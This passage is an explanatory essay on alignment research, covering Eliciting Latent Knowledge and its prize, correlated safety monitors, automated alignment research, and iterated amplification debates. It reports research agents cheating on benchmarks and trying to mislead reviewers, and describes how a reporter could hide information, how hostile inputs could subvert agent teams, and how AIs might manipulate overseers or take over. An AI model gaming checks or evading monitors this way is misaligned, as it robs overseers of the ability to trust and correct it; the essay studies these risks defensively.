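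"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this as a problem that people might still solve. It compares the situation to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules unaided, but they could study the code as it ran and perhaps recognise quite quickly which parts corresponded to familiar things. Nobody could describe how to do this for every possible Bayes net, though. Matching the AI's concepts to human ones became a separate subproblem, called ontology identification. The paper leaves open whether it makes up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5 per cent.

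### Changing which reporter training prefers

Better data had not separated the two reporters, so the builder turned to their internal workings. Training normally minimises the reporter's errors. To this the builder added a penalty for some feature that the human simulator should have more of, so that if both reporters made the same number of errors, training would favour the one with the smaller penalty.

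An obvious approach is to penalise complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator only has to translate between the predictor's concepts and ours. But as the predictor grows, its concepts may move further from ours, making the translation more complex while the model of a person stays the same size. Simulating a person may eventually become the simpler option.

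A penalty on computation is harder to defeat. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, and the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to compute separately what a person would conclude. The breaker can reply that this extra computation might be small on the training questions. The authors thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, and they could not rule out a clever dataset that gave the direct translator a lasting advantage.

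They also considered penalizing the reporter for waiting. The predictor works out what happens in the room before it finishes the video, so an honest reporter should be able to answer earlier than one that needs to see the video. The breaker imagines a robber who first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is disabled, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that predicts the owner's belief can therefore answer before an honest one.

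None of the proposals survived as a worst-case solution, but the authors became more hopeful. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator. Several of their ideas now seemed to do that in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

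### What the prize produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to play as the builder, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposed strategy. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards to eight people, out of 30 proposals. By the end of the contest in February 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

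ARC gave prizes to proposals that dealt with every counterexample it had listed so far, and a prize did not mean that ARC thought the proposal solved ELK. ARC offered a new counterexample to each of the main families of winning proposals, though in at least one case it was not sure that the bad reporter would be feasible to compute.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing what is going on inside the predictor. The direct translator should do well at this because its answers contain real information about the predictor's state. But a dishonest reporter could hide the same information in its choice of words, and ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this simple trick would break. Other versions limited the reporter to short answers and checked them for consistency. The breaker could defeat these only by imagining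 a reporter that hid information in a consistent but false account of things people can't observe, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantially more pessimistic assumption, so it gave prizes to the versions that could be broken only this way.

Another winning idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that direct translation would be the easiest strategy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, because they expect an AI that becomes honest early in training to stay honest. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor begins to use a second, very different way of representing the world. Although the predictor gives the new representation very little weight at first, the reporter needs a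 complete new dictionary to translate it, and simulating a person may be easier than learning that dictionary.

ARC found some new ideas and counterexamples among the entries, but said that most entries explored approaches it had also considered. ARC may have already identified most of the promising options, or people who had just read its report may tend to have similar ideas. The contest does show that other researchers could use the procedure, and that their repairs sometimes forced the breaker to make more pessimistic assumptions.

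### Rejecting methods that would have worked

A real neural network does not reason with one tidy Bayes net, so a proposal that fails under that assumption might still work well on every AI anyone builds. Training the reporter on easy questions could be enough. The breaker's story doesn't show how often that method would fail, so someone who rejects the method because of the story may be giving up the easiest solution.

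Christiano and colleagues reply that a messy AI would probably still do some of its reasoning in ways that resemble the simple cases. They also find it strange to expect a method to work on a complicated mind if it fails on a simple one. In the methodology post, Christiano says he has not seen any alignment scheme whose success depends on the AI being complicated.

He also wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. Broken proposals can still help with empirical work. The ELK report predicts that a best-guess practical approach would use many of its ideas, and experimenters can learn from a counterexample what kind of failure to look for.

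This answers the objection as long as everyone remembers the limits of the breaker's counterexample. A counterexample in a contrived world is a good reason not to call a method a worst-case solution, but it does little to justify leaving the method untested.

One commenter had the opposite worry, that a method might work on all the toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano agreed that this would be an open question. He thought researchers were still far from an algorithm that handled even the toy cases, and he suspected that such an algorithm would have roughly the right form.

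### Failures that nobody imagines

Even if researchers can't think of a plausible failure story, one might exist, and a superhuman AI might find it. When a commenter distinguished between not finding a failure story and there being none, Christiano said the distinction would not matter until there was an algorithm nobody could break. Researchers could then try to explain why failure stories seemed impossible to find, and the explanation might become a strong argument for safety.

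He thought researchers would at best end up with convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, not a proof. He would still want to attack the trained system with hostile inputs, and to change the training in the ways that seem worst but should leave the safety argument intact.

Another commenter compared this with cryptography, where practical systems with supposed proofs of security have still turned out to be vulnerable, and asked Christiano why the comparison had not made him much more pessimistic. Christiano thought that theorists could usually have described the attacks beforehand, and that the systems failed mainly because nobody gave security enough priority. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where careful analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

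The method seems weakest to me here, because its final evidence is that people who may all think alike couldn't think of a way for the algorithm to fail. Several years of unsuccessful attacks would be much stronger evidence if they came from researchers who wanted it to fail.

### Deciding when to stop

The procedure can end with an unbroken algorithm or with a general reason why the problem is so hard. Until then, researchers can always try another repair, and the method has no rule for deciding how many failed repairs are too many.

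People objected early on that iterated amplification would struggle with tasks such as translating between languages when each helper knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later objection was mostly a clearer and more general version of the same point, and asked what had changed to make it a reason to look for a different algorithm. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how each version could fail, but until mid-2017 he had still thought that something like it might work without too many big changes.

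He added that there is no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and adopting a new one. This is reasonable for someone who only wants a method that works, but it makes the record hard to judge, because people can see the same events as either a successful repair or an abandoned proposal. ELK has a similar problem. ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. That forecast is useful, but it isn't a rule for when to give up, and ARC's later search for heuristic explanations can be read as either a new attempt at the problem or a retreat from the original approach.

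### Why expect a repair to exist?

Repeatedly repairing a proposal makes sense only if there is a decent chance that one of the repairs will work. Christiano said his optimism about finding a worst-case strategy came largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. He also thought it resembled problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often find either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one. He admitted that alignment is much less precisely stated than those problems, and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about the method.

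Yudkowsky objected to another of these intuitions in the comments. The post had originally called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that it should be possible to avoid. Yudkowsky found this bizarre, since he and Christiano agreed that optimising hard for almost anything produces such misalignment by default. He thought a newcomer would conclude that an AI becomes dangerous only if somebody adds unusual code to it. In his view, Christiano was taking for granted a way to prevent the failure that did not yet exist, and that nobody could describe well enough for an ordinary programmer to even outline the code.

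Another commenter answered that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet it would be strange for a real bridge to collapse as soon as builders finished it. The reply was that engineers can sketch a bridge that stays up, but nobody can do the same for a safe AI.

Christiano said he was relying on a more basic intuition. If he wrote a program and it started searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that something had gone badly wrong and that he could have prevented it. He accepted that such behaviour might be the default in some sense, just as insecure software is the default, but he thought both came from avoidable design mistakes. He did not feel the same way about bridges. If asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, he would first ask why it should be.

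His intuition is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's demand for a method someone could write down. The phrase is no longer in the post's introduction, but Christiano still says later in the post that egregious misalignment feels weird to him.

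## The case for using an imperfect method within its limits

Other researchers think people can still use a flawed method below the point where the flaw makes it fail. Human ratings, for example, fail once an AI can make a bad plan look good to the people rating it. A weak AI can't do that reliably, so ratings may still be a sensible way to train one.

A limited method has two uses on this view. Developers can combine it with other limited methods and hope that each catches what the others miss. They can also use it to build an AI that is safe enough to help find a better method. Some researchers, for example, see debate as a method for intermediate levels of capability. Neither use requires a solution that works in the worst case, but developers need to know roughly where each method's limit lies and have something better by the time they reach it.

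### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose a developer tests an AI before release, monitors its outputs and scans its internal workings for signs of deception. Each safeguard misses 10 per cent of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, then out of 1,000 dangerous failures the tests miss 100, the monitor misses 10 of those, and the scan misses one of the last 10, so together they miss 0.1 per cent. But if the safeguards all have the same weakness, they may all miss the same 100 failures, in which case the combination is no better than one safeguard alone.

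Even a small overlap makes the safeguards much less effective in combination. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 failures exploit a weakness that all three safeguards share, and the safeguards miss the rest independently. Each still misses 100 in total, but together they miss about 11 instead of one. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness could not bring that number below 10. A developer could do better than independence by designing each safeguard to cover the others' gaps, but an AI trying to get past them would look for any gaps that remained.

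Christiano thinks many of today's methods would fail together. In August 2026, after returning to ARC as its executive director, he guessed there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Control means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

Much current research tries to influence how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Christiano finds this work promising but expects its successes and failures to be highly correlated. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details of training. Every method that works by adjusting those details would then fail together. Penalising bad behaviour might only teach the model to avoid the penalty, and a powerful model could do that by stopping people from noticing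 the behaviour.

Monitoring and control share a different weakness. They stop working when people cannot recognise a malicious action even after somebody points it out. Christiano says nobody knows when that will happen, but he expects it to affect many of these methods together. Better ways to detect misalignment would warn developers, but developers would then have to respond with the same methods or slow down.

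If he is right, developers may not notice the limit until they have passed it. He also doubts that anyone would learn how to replace the methods by watching them fail. A model that hacks into a company to earn reward and a model that tries to take over a government might differ only in capability.

Christiano's estimate still leaves a 70 to 80 per cent chance that existing methods could work in principle. Even if they could, he thinks an AI could take over because developers might not apply them well enough. He considers reducing that risk the natural job for most technical people. He sees ARC's agenda as a backup, with about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

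One commenter thought the estimate made no sense because Christiano had written in the same post that modern AI systems are not aligned with what people intend. The commenter asked how the methods that produced those systems could "scale" to anything. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He does not expect existing systems to take over, and he thinks developers could push existing methods much further.

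The commenter still doubted that there was much to push. They thought most of what people call alignment work was ordinary training by reward on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. They also had the impression that recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at similar rates in all models, although some developers had invested much more in alignment than others.

Christiano and the commenter are partly talking about different objectives, since an AI can ignore what people want without trying to take over. But the point about incidents matters for both, because if spending more on a method makes no visible difference today, there is less reason to expect that using it more intensively will prevent a takeover later. The commenter offered an impression rather than a measurement, so the point is a reason to collect data but not yet a refutation.

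### Getting help from AI

Leike proposed the other use of a limited method in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, published on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2022, while he worked at OpenAI. He thought people might not be able to discover a permanent solution to alignment unaided, so he wanted to build an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors.

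Such an AI would not need access to the open internet. It would not have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it sometimes said something useful, so Leike's plan does not depend on a full solution to ELK. It also would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. People could have it generate a million ideas and keep the best one.

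In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith gives a reason to think that building an AI that can safely do alignment research is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. An aligned superintelligence could do this research, so building the AI researcher is at most as hard as building an aligned superintelligence. People might manage to build the AI researcher even if they could not align a superintelligence without its help.

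This shows only that the goal is no harder. People may still be unable to reach it, and reaching it may not be enough. Carlsmith warns that developers may not have the time or money for enough research, and that an AI might deliberately sabotage its work. Leike admits that an AI able to do alignment research might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress even more. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI clever enough to invent the missing methods would already be too dangerous to use.

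### Is it easier to judge a solution than to produce one?

Leike's plan depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. He also argued that if people can't judge proposals, even with help from AI, they can't safely adopt good proposals from other people either.

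Some of his readers thought that the second argument overlooked an important difference between human researchers, who make honest mistakes, and an AI trained to win reviewers' approval. Such an AI may learn to produce whatever persuades the reviewers, whether that is a good proposal or a bad one whose flaws they can't see. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimise for it.

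One commenter used invented numbers to illustrate how bad this could be. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. An AI that chose at random among the promising ones would find a correct one about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. With more time, the reviewer would rule out many bad proposals, but perhaps nowhere near enough.

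An obvious reply is that most of the persuasive documents a person could write are also wrong, but human researchers do not choose among them at random. We therefore can't conclude much from the proportion of wrong documents until we know how the AI arrives at its proposals. People do have an advantage, because they know something about how they reached their own ideas and can often tell whether a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. An AI might reach a conclusion in a way unlike human reasoning and then write a familiar-looking argument for it.

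The length of the review also matters. Fooling someone who skims a proposal is probably easier than writing a good one, but if well-informed critics have weeks to look for flaws, writing a good proposal may become the easier way to pass.

Researchers disagreed about whether recognising a good solution is easier than inventing one even in cryptography, where the claim looks strongest. One thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier. Another guessed that only about 10 per cent of the effort behind AES, a widely used cipher, went into designing it, and the rest went into learning which attacks a good cipher has to resist. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. If that guess is right, judging ciphers looks easy today mainly because people have spent decades learning how to do it, and nobody has done the equivalent work for alignment.

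Leike conceded part of the point. He thought it unlikely that people could reliably reject every bad proposal without help, though he wasn't certain that unaided review would fail for the first useful systems. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at writing them. Under his plan, reviewers can reject many good proposals, because the AI can always produce more, but they must not accept a bad one that matters.

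Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating research depends on its type. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies in a test. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, in which people have to interpret results but can check their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating both. He worries most about conceptual research, such as criticising a plan that nobody can test yet, because people can only think and argue about it, which in philosophy and politics often leaves them disagreeing for a very long time.

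He would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to improve the tools for judging other research. Thousands of AIs could test ways of helping people evaluate difficult work, or study the inside of a model to learn when to trust it. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If early AI researchers might be schemers, he would prefer to find another plan or remove the scheming. Developers could use suspected schemers as a dangerous and temporary last resort, but only for work that people can check very thoroughly.

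### A test on failures that people can measure

AI systems can already do some of the research in which a numerical score measures progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then tried a broader set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief).

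For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again.

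Each method was scored on a benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the original model got b and the trained model got s, where 1 is perfect, the method scored (s − b)/(1 − b). Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if one benchmark showed no improvement. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

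Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. The leading methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods did better in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their results did not generalise.

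Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea made no noticeable difference.

The comparison with human researchers exaggerates the agents' advantage. For deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent with 20 per cent for the humans, but the human figure is the average of six proposals, while the agents' figure comes from their best methods. Anthropic says the best AI method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is more likely to include some luck, whereas the humans got one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore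 do not call it a direct comparison, and they suggest that people could refine promising methods that AI finds.

They came closer to Leike's plan by asking a model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised Opus's score on Petri to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

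This is encouraging, but the capability gap was tiny, at 156 against 158 on a general index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for Petri here, whereas in the main experiment Petri was a separate test. Nobody checked whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of those attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspicious transcripts, so its reviews may have missed the same problems as its research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught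 most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning, but it warns that they might not in future models.

### Research that nobody can score

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The first version also said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, while the later one refers to evaluations chosen in advance. The narrower wording is more accurate because people still have to decide whether a benchmark score measures deception, even if the score is calculated objectively.

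Chen and colleagues name ELK as an example of research that is much harder to supervise. As in the vault example, an honest reporter and one that simulates a person would get the same score, so an agent trying to improve the score would have no reason to prefer the honest one. New or extremely rare failures cause a similar problem because nobody has built benchmarks for them.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming. They focus on how a developer decides whether the next system is safe. Somebody must judge how much each experiment shows about that system's behaviour in the real world, then combine all the experiments into one estimate of the risk. Human judgement on these questions is often systematically wrong, and an AI trained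 on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

Shared weaknesses are also a problem when somebody combines the evidence. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper would, even though they look very convincing together. The final estimate could then be badly wrong even if each paper reported its results accurately. AIs with the same parameters and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

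Researchers in other sciences make mistakes like these and usually correct them later. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on that, because a developer who trusts a mistaken assessment may release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. This concern counts against Carlsmith's plan to automate experimental work first. He accepts that someone will have to use the combined experimental results to judge whether an AI is safe, and hopes that people can do so without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as AI produces more research and its arguments become less familiar.

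They propose measuring the problem on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Non-experts would get various kinds of help judging an AI's work, and the experts' answers would show how often the non-experts were wrong. Researchers could also ask AI systems to continue finished projects whose results were not in the systems' training data. Either experiment would give a better idea of where human review stops working, if later systems make mistakes similar to those in the test.

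## Iterated amplification: does alignment survive repeated delegation and copying?

Iterated amplification is meant to keep human judgement useful on tasks that no person can judge alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones.

### One round of the scheme

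Call the person H and the current assistant A[n], where n is the number of rounds completed. Each round has two steps:

1. Amplification. H receives a difficult question, divides it into smaller ones, gives them to many copies of A[n] and combines their answers. This team is slower than a single copy of A[n] but can do more.
2. Distillation. Developers train a new assistant, A[n+1], to produce the team's answers by itself and much faster.

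H might plan a hospital by asking one copy of A[n] to estimate the number of patients, another to compare building sites and a third to look for ways the plan could go wrong. Once A[n+1] can plan a hospital on its own, H can ask several copies to plan one hospital each while H concentrates on the health service of a whole region.

The argument for safety is inductive. The first assistant, A[0], is weak enough to trust. If a team made up of the human H and trustworthy assistants is trustworthy, and training makes the next assistant as trustworthy as the team, then every later assistant is trustworthy. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can build one with an IQ of 199. The gap between the smartest AI people can trust and the one they are training would therefore always be small.

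Even a small chance of losing alignment in each round matters over many rounds. Suppose each round has a 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, and nothing restores it once it is lost. The chance that alignment survives 50 rounds is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. It rises to about 95 per cent if each round is 99.9 per cent reliable, and falls to about 0.5 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. The scheme therefore needs either extremely reliable rounds or some way to repair errors between them.

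One critic pointed out that an AI is usually aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, does what people want as long as it can't influence which messages they send. Each round therefore has to preserve more than good behavior on the tasks A[n] had, because H will give A[n+1] harder tasks and A[n+1] will have more ways to carry them out.

Christiano answers that the early assistants need to learn what he calls corrigibility, rather than everything H values. Corrigibility roughly means trying to help the user and keep the user in control. An assistant that is slightly wrong about how to be helpful may still let people correct it, whereas one with slightly wrong values may have a reason to manipulate people into accepting them. Even a commenter who explained this idea sympathetically warned that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values.

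### Capability, reliability and security

In 2016 Christiano divided the difficulty of amplification into three problems. Capability amplification turns many fast, weak agents into one slower, stronger agent. Reliability amplification reduces the chance that an agent fails at random. Security amplification makes it harder to find inputs on which the agent nearly always fails.

The second problem arises because a naive solution to the first makes the agent less reliable. Suppose H combines the work of ten assistants, each with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and a single failure is enough to ruin the result. The team then fails almost 10 per cent of the time. Distillation would copy that failure rate into the next assistant, and another round would raise it again.

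In Christiano's remedy, three copies discuss a question, each proposes an action, and they choose the proposal that most of them approve. Suppose each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of being bad, and the vote goes wrong only if at least two are bad. The chance of exactly two bad copies is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance of three is 0.1 per cent. Voting therefore cuts the failure rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

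The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The copies fail independently. If the same question confuses all three, the failure rate stays at 10 per cent. Copies of one neural network are likely to share many such weaknesses.
- No copy is much cleverer than the others. At least one of the three is bad about 27 per cent of the time. If a bad copy could always persuade the two good ones, voting would raise the failure rate from 10 per cent to 27 per cent.
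- Good copies can agree. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing among them at random. If the agents can't recognise one another's good answers, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent.

Long projects make agreement even harder. Three agents might each have a sensible plan and choose one by vote. But if only the agent that wrote the plan understands it well enough to carry it out, the other two can't take over when that agent fails. So Christiano wanted the agents to develop a shared understanding of the plan. He thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

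Voting does work well in some settings. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of notes on language models, describes a system called MAKER that completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. But MAKER also had a deterministic check on its answers, which isn't available to a person who asks for advice about a hospital or about whether an AI is manipulating anyone.

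Voting also can't help with an input that makes every copy fail. Christiano's example is an agent that misbehaves whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". As a remedy, he proposed meta-execution, which divides an input into pieces so small that no agent ever sees the whole. One copy might handle a single word, and another might know only that some assertion has some property. An attacker would then have to make the team generate the phrase, which Christiano hoped would be much harder than sending it.

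Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) later offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that meta-execution might protect each agent but leave the team as a whole open to attack. It is surprisingly easy for computer systems to become able to run arbitrary programs, even when nobody designs them to, so a hostile message could act as a program that the team carries out piece by piece, with no single agent seeing anything suspicious. William Saunders added that giving each agent less information could make such an attack harder to notice.

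Christiano eventually added a note to his original proposal saying it was now clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. He still considered the basic approach plausible.

### Can many short lives add up to deep thought?

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of the scheme, and Christiano inserted replies. Yudkowsky began with the fact that a system can do things that none of its parts understand. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, an English speaker follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, good people could run a computer program together by passing slips of paper to one another according to simple rules. If none of them understood what the program was doing, their goodness would have no effect on it.

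This was a serious worry because each person in the scheme works for only a day. Distillation needs many examples, and developers could not collect enough if each one took a month. Yudkowsky asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus, if each helper started the day knowing arithmetic and could understand algebra by the evening. He could not see how they would do this unless they were blindly running some more intelligent program, which their good intentions would not control.

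Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He relied on a narrower claim, that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He also accepted that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for an unlimited time. But he expected people, even if each had only a short time, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

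Iterated amplification depends on how much intellectual work people can divide into pieces. A participant in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* gave creative insight as a hard case. Someone who has thought about a problem for months may suddenly think of a solution, and they usually can't say how they found it. It is hard to see what instructions they could give to a hundred helpers.

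Corrigibility may also be difficult to divide among helpers. The researcher Wei Dai won the largest award, $5,000, for a post and discussion about this. He compared the problem to translation. A fluent speaker has many intuitions about a language, but may be unable to use most of them if she sees only a word or two at a time. Similarly, a helper who sees only a fragment of a request may be unable to tell whether the complete answer would leave the user in control.

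These subproblems conflict because smaller pieces protect each helper from hostile inputs but make the helper less likely to understand the task. Some piece size may work for both, but evidence that each problem can be solved separately does not show that such a size exists.

### How exact must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky most liked the scheme because exact imitation would avoid one of the main dangers of training an AI to win approval. He illustrated the danger with a program that solves a Rubik's cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out secret phone signals. An AI trained to pass the test might produce a program with or without such hidden behavior. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would produce only what that person would have written.

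But Yudkowsky thought a perfect copy would be extremely hard to build. Imitating a Go master so well that a scholar can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. An AI that could imitate a person in every respect would need all of that person's abilities and probably more, so developers would have a dangerous AI before the first round of amplification. A weaker AI might be safer, but its imitation would be less exact, and he expected the protection to disappear quickly as the errors grew. An AI that merely passed as human in conversation could still behave badly in ways a person can't detect.

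Christiano agreed with most of this and said he did not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to solve two other problems instead. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer examines the weaker agent's thinking to detect whether it has chosen an action for its harmful side effects. The second was to make the agent reliable in the worst case, by finding inputs on which it would behave badly or showing that there were none. He said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that solving either problem was impossible.

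The amplified team is the overseer in this plan, so the plan works only if the team is smarter than the agent it oversees. It is therefore important that the team's own members never optimise for H's approval. The critic who gave the spam filter example described how they could come to do so by accident. Suppose H asks many copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to find plans that H accepts quickly. After a few more rounds, the assistants might be very good at manipulating H, who would have only those assistants to help detect the manipulation. The same critic thought this particular problem would be easy to patch, but doubted that patching one problem after another would ever give enough confidence that none remained.

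Another proposed safeguard was to train a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one was honest, and to test them against real people whenever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the AI a million times slower and might require millions of tests, each taking someone a day. Christiano thought far fewer tests might be enough, but he agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and said that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". He had already become pessimistic about methods of this kind and now preferred to inspect and verify the agent.

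### A reply to each objection, but no complete design

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection only by changing the scheme in a way that made another problem worse. He could find no version in which all the answers held at once. He would have needed to believe four things to take the scheme seriously in practice: that developers could build the imitators in time, that imperfect copies of copies would still be good, that the copies could together do something decisive for the world, and that people could trust the imitators without an absurd number of tests or an enormous cost. He concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless developers already had an aligned superintelligence.

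Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but he did not see why they should be as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He said most of them would also affect the alternatives, including MIRI's mathematical research on idealised agents, where he thought MIRI was putting off the same questions. In his own experience, he was making continuous progress rather than getting stuck.

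Yudkowsky's complaint is strong against any claim that the scheme was ready, but Christiano made no such claim. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists half a dozen obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach, and says he is looking for arguments that natural attempts to repair a problem would systematically fail. Such an argument would come close to showing that a flaw is fatal. Yudkowsky had argued that several repairs did not fit together, but not that all possible repairs would fail. He still wanted donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use, because he thought people rarely had ideas that truly addressed even one of the difficulties.

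The disagreement continued after the exchange. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, reports that Christiano was still relatively optimistic about amplification. MIRI thought his approach only hid the central difficulty of alignment, but he was not yet convinced that alignment had a central difficulty.

### What early experiments could show

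Christiano's first suggestion for settling the dispute was an experiment on some simple task for which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He did not mean having AI systems invent a new training method, which was far beyond the systems of 2018. The two ended the exchange without agreeing on a task.

Christiano had already tried meta-execution in a programming project of his own. It made him significantly more optimistic that people could divide reasoning in this way, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. Ought, a research organisation, set out to study the question more systematically under the name factored cognition, the division of sophisticated reasoning into small tasks. Someone who had worked with Ought for a few months said in 2018 that the subject was still quite theoretical. This person liked that people could inspect the small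 tasks and find where a mistake came from, although distillation would make that harder.

In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei also described the first machine learning work as preliminary and expected later versions to include human feedback. The work could therefore show whether a network can learn from a signal built from easier problems, but not whether a team of people and assistants stays aligned as it grows.

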